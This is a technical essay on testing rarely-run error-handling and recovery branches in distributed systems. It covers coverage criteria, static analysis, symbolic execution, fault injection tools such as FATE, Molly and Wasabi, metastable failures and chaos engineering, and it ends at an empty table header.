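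Candea and Fox expected systems designed this way to process fewer requests per second, and they thought the approach would be impractical for many applications outside Internet services. It requires important data to be kept in dedicated stores that can survive a crash. It also requires most requests to be idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect.

A smaller change can have a similar effect. In an earlier essay, *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), Gabrielson describes a program that sends messages to a service that may be down. Programmers usually propose sending the message and writing it to disk only if that fails. He recommends always writing to disk first. This is slower on average, but a team that can't tolerate the delay on a normal day probably can't tolerate it during an outage either.

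Static stability avoids the need for emergency action by preparing for the failure in advance. Amazon's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes services spread over three separate groups of data centres, called zones, with 50% more capacity than they need. If one zone fails, the other two can carry the load without starting new servers. In general, n equal zones need n/(n − 1) times the capacity the load requires to withstand the loss of one, which is twice as much for two zones, 1.5 times for three and 1.33 times for four.

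The same principle applies to data. *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends refreshing a system's configuration at fixed intervals whether or not anything is wrong. If a refresh fails, the system uses the previous value and raises an alarm.

Routine use mostly tests a branch under ordinary conditions. A server that recovers from a crash every day could still fail when thousands of others restart at the same time, as servers did in the Microsoft outage.

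### Keeping a branch rare and paying to test it

Some branches are necessary but too expensive or disruptive to use every day. Uber originally paid for enough capacity in each region to handle all its traffic, an approach called static stability, which left its processors only about 20% busy on average. The company is now reducing its total capacity from twice what it needs to 1.3 times. Less critical services normally use the reserve, and Uber evicts them during a full-peak failover.

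Bansal and colleagues report that Uber cut about one million processor cores from a baseline of four million. Doing so added new contingency branches, in which Uber has to shut down services, take machines from data analysis jobs and restart many of the services elsewhere within an hour. Preparing for this required a central team of about 50 engineers, some 43 drills in production and more than 70 in a test environment. During a 17-hour failover in January 2026, the availability of core trips stayed at 99.97%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single event reported by the company itself.

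Before writing tests for a branch, a team can often simplify it. Circuit breakers, which stop all calls to a service after too many errors, are a common defence against excessive retries. Amazon found that they add a mode that is hard to test, and instead gives each client a limited number of retries. Once a client has used these up, it can retry only at a fixed rate.

### Choosing what happens when a dependency fails

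For each branch that remains, someone has to decide what the system does when data or a service it needs is missing. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, customers' traffic stopped because software failed to read a new bot-detection file. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's repair plan, identified two places where a better response would probably have protected customers. The code that read the file could have used validated default values, and the main proxy could have let traffic through when the bot-detection module failed.

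In 2026, Cloudflare announced that its systems would use the last good configuration where possible. Where they can't, its teams have decided case by case whether to let traffic through or block it. If the bot-detection file is unreadable again, the software is supposed to keep using the old one, or let traffic through if the old one is missing too.

| Response | Where it fits | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
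| Keep the last good configuration | Data that goes out of date slowly | The system continues to allow access that someone has since withdrawn |
| Let traffic through | Filters whose absence does less harm than an outage | An attacker who can break the filter can switch it off |
| Block traffic | Checks of identity, payment or permission | A fault locks out legitimate users, including the people trying to repair it |

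Cloudflare ran into the last of these risks in both 2025 outages, when its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. In the November outage, some customers also could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare check that was down. The company has since created backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised its emergency procedures in April 2026.

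Cloudflare says the completed work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible for failures its engineers have already studied, but the work also adds new branches. One lets bot traffic through only when the new file is bad and the old one is missing, so it will rarely run and needs its own entry in the register.

### Ranking the branches

A team with limited time can rank branches by expected yearly harm:

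Expected harm = (demands per year × chance of failure × loss per failure) + (false activations per year × loss per false activation)

Suppose the company with the database agent makes 200 moves a year and ten of them time out. A retry is appropriate in eight of those cases. In the other two, the server was only slow, so the retry duplicates records. The last column of the table shows the cost without the branch. For the retry, this assumes that the agent would stop at every timeout and each stop would cost $1,000.

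| Branch | Harm from failures | Harm from false activations | Total | Without the branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restore from a snapshot | 0.2 × 30% × $500,000 = $30,000 | 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000 | $32,000 | $100,000 |
| Retry after a timeout | 8 × 5% × $1,000 = $400 | 2 × $5,000 = $10,000 | $10,400 | $10,000 |
| Stop and page the engineer | 2 × 10% × $20,000 = $4,000 | 6 × $500 = $3,000 | $7,000 | $40,000 |

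The retry would rank last if the company counted only failures, but false activations move it to second place and make it slightly worse than having no retry. The company could remove the retry, or keep it and add an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the server recognise a repeated request. If the key prevents the duplicates, it will eliminate most of the $10,000.

The harness should attach the key itself, because a model may choose the wrong one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models simulated software tasks in which a tool call had timed out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when an extra key was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly all 40 times.

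The ranking also depends on rates that nobody knows well. If the restore is needed between 0.05 and 0.5 times a year and fails between 5% and 60% of the time, its total harm ranges from $3,250 to $152,000. If between one and five of the ten timeouts are false, the retry's harm ranges from $5,450 to $25,250. If the page fails between 2% and 50% of the time, its harm ranges from $3,800 to $23,000. The restore ranks last if all the low values are right and first by a wide margin if all the high values are.

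To rank the restore by a single figure, the company should average the low and high values. If these are equally likely and the two rates are independent, the average is 0.275 demands a year and a 32.5% chance of failure, for a total expected harm of about $46,700. But the same database upgrade might make copies fail more often and also break the restore tool. If both rates are always high or low together, the expected harm rises to about $77,600. The restore is therefore a good branch to test first, especially if a trial on a spare server takes only a day.

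## Checking error-handling code by coverage and formal analysis

A large program has thousands of error handlers, and rehearsing one restore on a spare server may take a day. A team can check many handlers with less effort by measuring which code its tests run, or by using tools that analyse the code for defects.

### Three measures of coverage

Coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that a set of tests has run. Suppose the harness in the database move stops the agent under this rule:

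abort if (A and B) or C

A is true if the copied data does not match the original, B if the agent has already used its one retry, and C if an engineer has pressed the stop button.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. A single test with A and B true does this, because it evaluates the rule and runs the abort. Branch coverage, which aviation standards call decision coverage, also requires the rule to come out false at least once. A second test with A false achieves that. But if C is false in both tests, both could pass even with the stop button disconnected.

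Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | A | B | C | Abort? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, so these four tests leave half of them untested.

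Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a logical expression with n conditions, compared with 2^n to test every combination. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reports that, of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne devices, about 81% had only one condition, but two had at least 36. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

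Aviation regulators accept software developed under the DO-178C standard. It requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) only for Level A software, whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. Level B requires branch coverage, and Level C statement coverage. DO-178B, the earlier version that Hayhurst and colleagues describe, had the same requirements.

Even MC/DC can miss a simple mistake. If a programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)", the stop button has no effect whenever the copied data matches the original. All four tests still pass, and a coverage tool would report full MC/DC for the faulty rule. Replacing test 4 with one in which A is false and B and C are true would expose the mistake and still satisfy the criterion for the correct rule.

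NASA's software handbook recommends rewriting requirements to avoid combined conditions where possible. The company could write one rule for the stop button and another for a failed copy. The stop button would then get its own test, and neither rule would need brackets that could be misplaced.

### What full coverage can miss

Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure and not a method of testing. Under the aviation standard, testers write tests from the requirements and then measure which code those tests ran. Code that did not run may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. Testers who instead write tests from the code cannot discover a requirement the programmers forgot. They also tend to accept whatever the program does as the expected result.

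Coverage tools cannot detect a missing error handler because they measure only how much of the existing code has run. In the Google Cloud outage, the code did not handle policies with blank fields, but tests with complete policies could have run every statement without revealing the omission.

A coverage tool also counts a line as covered once it runs, whether or not the result is correct. A test of a database restore might pass because the restore script reported no error, even though the restored database was empty. To catch this, the test needs to compare the restored records with the originals.

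In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes examined how well coverage predicts the quality of tests. They generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, made small artificial changes to the programs, and counted how many changes each set detected. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detection was low to moderate. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding undertested code but is a poor target to set for tests.

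In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues disputed the practice of holding the number of tests fixed. A team that aims for higher coverage normally gets there by writing more tests, so a comparison at equal size leaves out part of the benefit. The dispute is about how much to trust a high coverage figure, but zero coverage of a handler still means that the tests have never run it.

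### Finding trivial mistakes in handlers

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Aspirator, the checker that Yuan and colleagues built, has one rule for each kind of trivial mistake in their study. It warns about a handler that is empty or only writes to a log, one that catches a broad class of exceptions and shuts down the system, and one that contains a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment.

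Aspirator checks each instruction in a compiled Java program that can throw an exception and finds the catch block that would receive the exception. It then knows which exceptions can reach each handler, so it can detect a handler that triggers a shutdown for several errors when the shutdown was meant for only one. An empty handler is sometimes harmless because the code after it deals with the error. Aspirator therefore gives no warning if, for example, the try block sets a variable that the program checks immediately after the handler.

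The team ran Aspirator on nine distributed systems or components with 36,745 handlers in total. Each analysis took less than 15 seconds on a laptop.

| Classification | Warnings | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug | 121 | The researchers could show that the handler could lead to a failure |
| Bad practice | 379 | They could not determine the consequences without knowing the system better |
| False alarm | 115 | They understood that the handler would not lead to a failure |

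Of the bugs, 101 were ignored errors. One was in HDFS, which replays a log of changes to recover users' data. If reading the log failed, an empty handler discarded the error, and the system could lose data without warning. Aspirator found new bugs in all nine systems, although most already used checkers with hundreds of rules.

The researchers reported 171 cases to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. They calculated a false alarm rate of 19%, but this counts every remaining bad practice as a valid warning. Developers rejected 17 of the 75 suspected bad practices on which they gave a verdict. If they had rejected the others at the same rate, about 30% of all the warnings would have been false alarms. Even then, developers would have had few false alarms to review, since Aspirator produced fewer than two warnings for every 100 handlers.

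To reduce false alarms, the team chose settings that exclude exceptions ignored during shutdown and cleanup, reasoning that the system was stopping anyway. Anyone checking an emergency shutdown procedure should remove this exclusion, because an ignored error there may mean that the system did not stop safely.

Aspirator would have caught the defects behind 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems that Yuan and colleagues studied. It misses handlers that do something plausible but wrong, because its rules don't depend on what a handler is supposed to do.

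### Tracing lost error codes

C has no exceptions, so a function usually reports an error by returning a code, which the caller has to save and check. If the caller discards the code, there may be no handler to inspect.

In *EIO* (2008), Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues traced error codes through the file systems and storage drivers of a 2006 version of Linux. Their tool started at each function that created an error code and followed the chain of calls until some function checked the code or lost it. Of 9,022 calls that could return one of 34 common codes, 1,153 (13%) discarded it. In the file systems, 19.6% of calls for writing data discarded the code, compared with 4.3% of calls for reading it.

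One of the discarded errors was in the code that some Linux file systems use to recover from a crash. This code replays a journal, a record of recent changes. If the disk failed to write those changes during the replay, the code ignored the error and continued. The researchers confirmed this by making disk writes fail on purpose.

The 13% can understate how often Linux mishandled errors, because the tool accepted any caller that checked the error code, even if the caller then did nothing useful. It can also overstate the problem, because some discarded codes are probably harmless. For example, 53 of the 54 calls to a function that removes a file system from the kernel's list ignored its result.

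About 871 of the 1,153 bad calls were to functions whose error codes most callers ignored. Gunawi and colleagues suspected that developers often ignored errors deliberately because the file system had no way to recover from them. Fixing such a case would require deciding what the file system should do when a write fails and then writing the code to do it, as adding a check alone would not be enough.

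*Error Propagation Analysis for File Systems* (Rubio González, Gunawi and colleagues, 2009) extended the analysis to error codes that a function saves and then loses. This happens when the function overwrites the code before checking it, or returns without checking it and the variable holding it goes out of scope.

### Calculating inputs that reach a defect

Symbolic execution is a way to calculate inputs that lead a program down a particular path. It can find defects that depend on unusual values, as in this short function from an imaginary migration tool:

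```c
int check_copy(int expected, int copied) {
    if (copied != expected) {
        int percent = 100 * copied / expected;
        log_percent(percent);
        return RESTORE;
    }
    return CONTINUE;
}
```

The function compares the number of rows in the original table with the number in the copy. If they differ, the error branch logs the percentage copied and requests a restore. Two tests, one with 100 rows in both tables and one with 100 in the original and 90 in the copy, achieve full statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC, and both pass even though the error branch contains a defect.

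KLEE, a tool that Cadar, Dunbar and Engler presented in *KLEE* (2008), would examine the function as follows:

1. It replaces the two numbers with symbols, e for the expected rows and c for the copied rows, which can initially take any value.
2. At the "if", it uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or shows that none exist. Both outcomes are possible, so KLEE splits the run in two. Each path has a path condition, which is what must be true for the program to follow it. The condition is c = e for the normal path and c ≠ e for the error branch.
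3. When the normal path ends, the solver finds values that satisfy its condition, such as e = 0 and c = 0. KLEE saves them as a test.
4. On the error branch, KLEE reaches a division and checks whether the divisor can be zero. The solver finds that e = 0 and c = 1 satisfy both c ≠ e and e = 0. KLEE saves these values as a test that crashes the program.
5. It then adds the condition e ≠ 0 and continues to the end of the error branch. The solver produces a third test, such as e = 1 and c = 0.

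Therefore, if the original table is empty and the copy is not, the handler crashes before it can request a restore. A programmer can reproduce the crash by running the ordinary program with the generated values.

Cadar and colleagues tested KLEE on the 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, a set of basic Unix tools for tasks such as listing and copying files. In about an hour per program, KLEE generated tests that covered 90.9% of a program's lines on average, compared with 68.4% for the developers' own tests, which had been built up over 15 years. KLEE also found ten bugs that crashed programs, three of which had been there for at least 15 years.

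KLEE can simulate failed requests to the operating system, such as a write to a full disk. Simulating these failures raised coverage of all the code from 79.9% to 84.5%. Coverage of pwd, which prints the name of the current directory, rose much more, from 21.2% to 72.6%. In these runs, KLEE simulated at most one failure on each path, so it could not find a handler that breaks when a second request also fails.

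The main obstacle to symbolic execution is path explosion. Each additional independent decision can double the number of paths, so 20 decisions can produce more than a million. When KLEE tested the Coreutils programs with one gigabyte of memory, the number of unfinished paths peaked at an average of 51,385 per program. These programs are small compared with a distributed database, where an error handler may run only after a long sequence of events on several machines. Yuan and colleagues suggested adapting symbolic execution to their method of working backwards from each handler, so that it would not have to explore every path.

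KLEE detects crashes and similar low-level errors, along with violations of conditions that programmers write into the code as assertions. If check_copy returned CONTINUE after a mismatch, KLEE would run the line and report nothing unless a programmer had added an assertion that a mismatch must lead to RESTORE. Cadar and colleagues also compared the output of Coreutils programs with that of independently written versions, which revealed incorrect results without anyone having to specify the correct ones.

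### Model checking and proof

A model checker explores the states that a system, or a simplified model of it, can reach. It is useful when a defect depends on the order of events. Ordinary testing of crash recovery, for example, would need a separate test for a crash at every possible moment.

For the retry branch in the database move, a model could include an agent, a server and messages that may arrive late or get lost. The checker tries the possible orders of events and looks for any that violate a stated property, such as "the server never writes the same record twice". It might find that a late reply leads to a retry and a duplicate record. An engineer can turn that sequence into a test.

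The number of states also grows very quickly, so engineers often limit the model to a few servers and retries. A clean result then applies only within those limits. A mathematical proof can establish a property for any number of servers or retries, but it usually takes much more work.

Both methods depend on assumptions about the environment. If the engineer builds the model so that a timeout always means the server did nothing, the checker will never produce the duplicate. A proof that a restore recovers every saved record may assume that a complete snapshot exists and that the disk stores what it has confirmed. If the snapshot job stops working, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the company's system. These assumptions therefore belong in the register's "Dependencies" field, where someone can check whether they still hold.

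### Tests and reviews by language models

Language models can reduce the work of writing tests for thousands of handlers. Zhong, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe exLong in *A Tool for Generating Exceptional Behavior Tests With Large Language Models*. exLong uses a model adapted from Meta's CodeLlama to write a test that should cause a given exception, using the sequence of calls that leads to the exception, the conditions that trigger it, and existing tests that follow a similar path without an error.

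Unlike a constraint solver, the model can generate inputs that do not satisfy the conditions, but running the test soon shows whether the exception occurs. Such a test mainly confirms that the program detects bad input. It may not show what happens in the handler further up the call stack that is supposed to recover from the error, and Yuan and colleagues found most of the serious mistakes in those handlers.

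*ThrowBench* (2025) tested whether models could predict which exception, if any, a program would throw for a given input. The best model, Qwen2.5 Coder, had an F1 score of 38%. F1 penalises both missed cases and wrong predictions. The models chose from a list of possible exceptions and were not asked to reason step by step. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the score is more useful as a reason to run the generated tests than as an estimate of current ability.

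Other projects use language models to prepare rules for static analysis. Aspirator's developers found it hard to extend their tool beyond Java because other languages do not always mark errors explicitly. According to *Automated detection of atomicity violations in large-scale systems* (2025), Chapman and colleagues addressed this problem by alternating between a static analyser and a language model to infer which values each function returns after an error. *KNighter* (2025) describes a system that uses a model to write checkers based on past bug fixes, so that similar mistakes can be found. The checkers can search a large program without the model having to process all of it.

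A company could use this approach after an outage to look for other handlers with the same defect. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) argues that patterns cannot fully capture flaws that depend on what a program is meant to do. This limit affects many error handlers, since more than half of the catastrophic failures in the 2014 study involved mistakes that required knowledge of the particular system to detect.

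Models can also help sort real warnings from false alarms, but wrongly dismissing a warning is risky. A model can confirm a bug by finding one run that triggers it, but to dismiss the warning it must rule out every such run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents EVIDENT, a tool that therefore leaves the ruling out to conventional program analysis. A language model reconstructs the surroundings of the suspicious code, and the analysis then determines whether the error is impossible there. Because a mistaken reconstruction could hide a real bug, the tool restricts what the model can build and checks the result.

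The researchers tested EVIDENT with four models on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. It kept all 40 bugs and removed between 78 and 102 of the false alarms, leaving 98 to 122 warnings for an engineer to review. When the models themselves decided which warnings to dismiss, each dismissed some real bugs. With no misses among 40 bugs, the 95% upper bound on EVIDENT's miss rate is about 7%, assuming that future bugs resemble these. The warnings covered driver code in general, so the result may differ for error handlers.

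*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, found that models were best at judging warnings about division by zero, the type of defect in check_copy, and worst at those about missing values, the type that crashed Google's Service Control and Cloudflare's proxy. Models also had difficulty when a decision depended on a long chain of conditions. A team that uses a model to dismiss warnings should therefore test it on defects from the team's own past incidents and measure, for each type of bug, how often it dismisses warnings about real defects.

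## Forcing error handling to run by injecting faults

Fault injection means causing an error on purpose to see how a system handles it. It runs the error handler together with the rest of the system, so it can reveal a recovery that finishes without reporting an error but leaves data in the wrong place. Engineers usually simulate a fault's effect rather than its cause. To test the response to a broken disk, for example, they make the write call return an error.

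### The procedure

A test of the retry branch in the database move could go like this:

1. Choose the fault, the place and the moment. The harness will discard the server's reply to a write after the server has stored the record, so the agent sees a timeout.
2. Write down what correct recovery looks like. Within a minute, the new database contains each record exactly once, and the agent has sent no more than one retry.
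3. Inject the fault while the agent moves a test database.
4. Observe the result. Confirm that the fault took effect, then compare the records with the expected result.
5. Restore normal conditions. Remove the fault, wait for background work to finish, and check that an ordinary move still succeeds.

The timing of a fault matters because the same fault can be harmless a little earlier. If the harness blocked the request before it reached the server, the retry would be correct and the test would pass. For the same reason, some tools for storage software inject crashes at selected points as the software saves data. According to *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026), they then check the recovered data against explicit rules.

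An injected fault that never takes effect looks the same as a successful recovery, so *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) requires realistic tests to check that the fault was active. Using the cloud software OpenStack, the paper compares rule-based faults with faults written by a language model. Researchers also inject faults into the tools that AI agents call, as in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026).

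### Why the expected result comes first

Without a description of correct recovery, an automated test can detect only failures that interrupt it, such as a crash. *FATE and DESTINI* (Gunawi, Do and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from HDFS, which stores three copies of each block of data. The client sends the block to one node, which passes it to a second, which passes it to a third. If the third node crashes, the client should continue with the first two, and a background process should make another copy later.

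Because of a bug, the client dropped the healthy second node and kept the dead third one. It then had to drop the third node too, and completed the write with a single copy. A test that checked only for errors would have passed. The researchers caught the bug with a rule that every surviving node in the chain must hold a valid copy when the write completes.

The rule also has to specify when to check. HDFS should spread copies over at least two racks, which are cabinets of servers. If a network fault leaves only one rack reachable, HDFS is right to keep all the copies there until the network recovers. It should then move some of them, but the background process counted copies without checking where they were. Requiring two racks during the fault would have raised a false alarm, so the researchers checked again after the system had settled, which exposed the bug.

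### Reducing the number of combinations

A system with 20 places to inject a fault needs 20 tests for single faults, 190 for pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 for triples (20 × 19 × 18 / 6). With 1,000 places, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At five seconds a test, the pairs would take 29 days and the triples 26 years. Injecting more than one kind of fault at each place adds further combinations.

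In Gunawi and colleagues' framework, FATE injects failures and DESTINI checks the result. FATE identifies each possible failure by the disk or network operation, the node, the type of message or file, and the kind of fault, such as a crash or corrupted data. At first, it tried every combination of up to three failures. Running the more than 40,000 combinations took 80 hours, although the tests covered only a few operations. Thousands of the runs failed, probably because of only tens of bugs.

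To reduce the number of test runs, FATE first injects one failure at a time and records which operations the recovery performs. Suppose failures A and B both lead to operation E, while C and D both lead to E and F. Testing a second failure at each recovery operation would take six runs: AE, BE, CE, DE, CF and DF. FATE treats A and B as equivalent because they lead to the same recovery operations, and likewise C and D, so it runs only AE, CE and CF.

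The other shortcut applies when several nodes run the same code. After testing a pair of failures on nodes 1 and 2, FATE skips the same pair on nodes 1 and 3. For two failure points on three nodes, this reduces the number of ordered combinations from 24 to four.

| HDFS operation | Failures per run | All combinations | With shortcuts | Bugs found either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Append to a file | 2 | 1,199 | 112 | 3 |
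| Append to a file | 3 | 7,720 | 618 | 3 |
| Write a file | 2 | 524 | 49 | 2 |
| Write a file | 3 | 3,221 | 333 | 2 |

The shortcuts cut testing time from 26 hours to 2.5 without missing any of these bugs, but the researchers could not prove that the shortcuts would never miss a bug.

Adding a third failure revealed nothing new in these tests, which injected only crashes during disk operations on storage nodes. Mixing different kinds of failure did reveal a bug that appeared only after three failures. The central HDFS server kept its records on three disks. It stopped updating one of them after a temporary write error, and later crashed. When it restarted, corrupted data made the outdated disk look like the newest, so the server loaded the old records and copied them over the good ones.

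In eight months, the team found 16 new bugs in HDFS, all of which the developers confirmed. Seven required design changes. The team specified the expected results in 74 checks of about five lines each, so this took little code. FATE could not reorder operations, so it may have missed bugs that depend on timing. *SequenceFI* (2026) presents a newer tool for timing faults in applications made up of many small services.

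### Working backwards from a good outcome

Alvaro and colleagues (2015), in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection*, took a different approach to the number of combinations. Their prototype, Molly, begins with a run that ended well and works out which faults could have prevented the result:

1. Molly runs the program without faults and records the lineage of the good outcome, which is the set of messages and calculations that produced it.
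2. A solver looks for sets of faults that would block every route to that outcome.
3. Molly injects one of these sets. If the outcome fails, it has found a bug. If the outcome survives, the program must have reached it by another route, such as a retry. Molly adds that route to the lineage and returns to the second step.
4. The search ends when the solver finds no more sets to try.

Suppose a record is saved on two servers and stays readable if either copy is available. Faults can occur in 20 places, and each copy depends on two of them, the message that delivers it and the server that stores it. Making the record unreadable takes one fault for each copy, so no single fault can do it, and only four of the 190 possible pairs can. A tester would learn nothing about this outcome from the other 186 pairs.

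If Molly finds no bug for an input, none exists within set limits on the number of faults and the length of the run. This guarantee depends on a complete lineage, which Molly obtains from programs written in a special language.

Netflix applied the method to the roughly 100 services used to start its app, which had 2^100, or about 10^30, possible combinations of working and failed services. In *Monkeys in Lab Coats II*, Alvaro and Andrus report 11 critical bugs from 200 experiments. Another version of the talk, *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, reports six from the same number of experiments, and The Register's *Netflix picks up Molly at university, scores harsh character assessment* (2016) reports five. Even five is a good result for 200 experiments. But Alvaro and Andrus listed richer lineage and the timing of events as future work, so bugs may have remained.

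### Testing retry code

Retries are common enough to justify a tool of their own. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, studied 70 retry bugs that developers had reported in eight open-source Java applications. The bugs fell almost equally into three groups:

| What was wrong | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to retry | 25 | A library that HBase used began to return a new temporary error, and for more than a year HBase did not retry it |
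| When to retry, or how often | 23 | A negative number in an HDFS setting allowed unlimited retries |
| How to retry | 22 | HBase left files behind after a failed attempt, and those files made every later attempt fail |

Each application had thousands of unit tests, and close to 10% of these reached code that could retry. The retries almost never ran, because temporary errors are rare on a test machine. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of the tests injected such an error, and most of those just checked that the right handler caught it. Developers had also limited retries to two or fewer in about 10% of the tests that reached retry code.

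The team's tool, Wasabi, reuses these tests. It must first find the retry code, which has no standard form. A static analyser looks for loops that can repeat after an exception and contain names such as "retry". The language model GPT-4 also reads the source files. Together they found 323 pieces of retry code. GPT-4 found 84 pieces that were not loops, but it missed 100 retry loops, mostly in long files.

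Wasabi then runs all the tests once to see which retry code each one reaches, and assigns each piece of retry code to one test. This planning reduced the number of runs with injected faults by a factor of 27 to 170. Finally, Wasabi restores the normal retry limits and runs each chosen test twice for each exception. In one run it throws the exception once, to see whether the program works after a retry. In the other it throws the exception up to 100 times, to see whether the program waits between attempts and eventually gives up.

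The original tests could not detect most retry bugs, so Wasabi adds three checks. It reports a missing limit if it has thrown 100 exceptions or the test has run for 15 minutes, and a missing delay if the program never pauses between attempts. It also reports a test that crashes with a different exception from the one injected. Crashes with the same exception, which made up about 90% of all crashes, usually mean that the program gave up correctly.

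In one HDFS test, Wasabi injected a single network error before the program had created all the objects it needed. The error handler tried to log those objects and crashed on a missing value.

The tests with injected faults produced 63 reports, of which the researchers judged 42 to be real bugs. Twenty were missing limits on retries, 17 were missing delays between retries, and five were mistakes in how the program retried. Wasabi also searched the code without running it, which brought the totals to 191 reports and 109 bugs the researchers considered real. The two methods had only 20 bugs in common, so a team using just one would miss many.

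Fault injection took around ten hours for most applications and reached only 135 of the 323 pieces of retry code. The rest either had no test that ran them or responded to error codes, which Wasabi did not inject. Fault injection also could not show whether a program should retry a particular error, because that depends on what the error means. Wasabi's three checks work without a written specification, but they can miss bugs that violate one, such as a retry that stores the same payment twice.

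### Overloads that outlast their cause

Retries can help keep a whole service down even when they have a limit and a delay. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for such failures. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task temporarily reduces its capacity to 600. Requests begin to time out and clients retry them, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying.

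Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least four of 15 major Amazon Web Services outages in a decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they studied. In more than 55%, engineers recovered by shedding load, for example by rejecting some requests. These shares are approximate because the reports were often vague and the researchers had to use their judgement.

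In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) show that a server's recovery from overload can depend on the size of its queue. They simulated a server that handles ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients give up after five seconds and retry up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to five. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it had still not recovered half an hour later.

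The queue length explains the difference. When the server handles ten requests a second, the last request in a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, and its client has given up by then. The server spends its time on answers nobody is waiting for, while retries can turn five new requests a second into as many as 30. In a queue of 35, the last request waits only about 3.5 seconds, so most clients get their answer in time and do not retry.

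A fault injection test can miss this failure if it runs on an idle system or ends as soon as the fault does. The tester has to apply a realistic load and keep measuring after removing the fault, until the queues and retries return to normal.

Failover can sustain an overload too. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2025) describes an Amazon outage on 30 July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a latent bug led the cluster manager to move all the data that received little traffic to a few servers. Those servers then sent unusually large status reports, which arrived late. The manager classified the servers as unhealthy, removed them and moved their data to other servers, which then sent large reports and were removed in the same way.

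A single test could expose the whole loop only if it had both pieces of data that receive little traffic and many pieces on each server. CSnake instead injects single faults into developers' existing tests and compares each run with the same test without the fault. One test might show that losing a server leads to an uneven distribution of data, and another that an uneven distribution leads to the loss of a server. CSnake joins the two results into a loop after checking approximately that both can happen under the same conditions.

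Qian and colleagues report 15 new bugs of this kind in five widely used systems. Developers had confirmed five of the bugs and fixed two. The check is approximate, so some of the other loops may be impossible in practice, but each gives engineers a specific failure to try to reproduce.

### Laboratory tests and live experiments

In a laboratory, engineers can corrupt data, crash every server and repeat a test thousands of times without affecting customers. But a small copy of the production system usually has less data, less traffic and different hardware. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect behind its 2026 outage partly because they concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores.

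Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, compare four ways to look for metastable failures, which get slower as they get more realistic. A mathematical model gives an answer in seconds and a simulation in minutes. An emulation, which runs on real cloud servers but replaces the service's work with waiting, takes hours. Stress tests of the real service take longer and need people to run them. The faster methods leave out details such as competition for processors and the behaviour of load balancers. After the overload, the share of retries was 20% higher in the emulation than in the simulation. The researchers therefore use the faster methods to choose settings for a few slower tests, and they say the predictions have little practical value until a test of the real system confirms them.

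Chaos engineering experiments inject faults into production systems, often with live traffic, as Alvaro and Tymon describe in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*. The tools cited in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) include Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers at random, and fault injection services from Amazon and Microsoft. *ChaosEater* (2025) used a language model to automate chaos engineering, but only in development environments, and its developers did not yet consider it practical.

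Injecting a fault into a live system can harm customers, so it makes sense only after the system has handled the same fault in the laboratory. The live experiment also needs a limit on how many customers it can affect and a rule for when to stop.

### A plan for one live experiment

Suppose an online shop serves 100,000 product pages a minute. Each page asks a separate service for a delivery date. If the answer does not arrive, the page should try once more and then appear without the date. About 0.2% of pages normally fail for other reasons. The shop could plan the experiment as follows:

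| Item | Plan |
| --- | --- |
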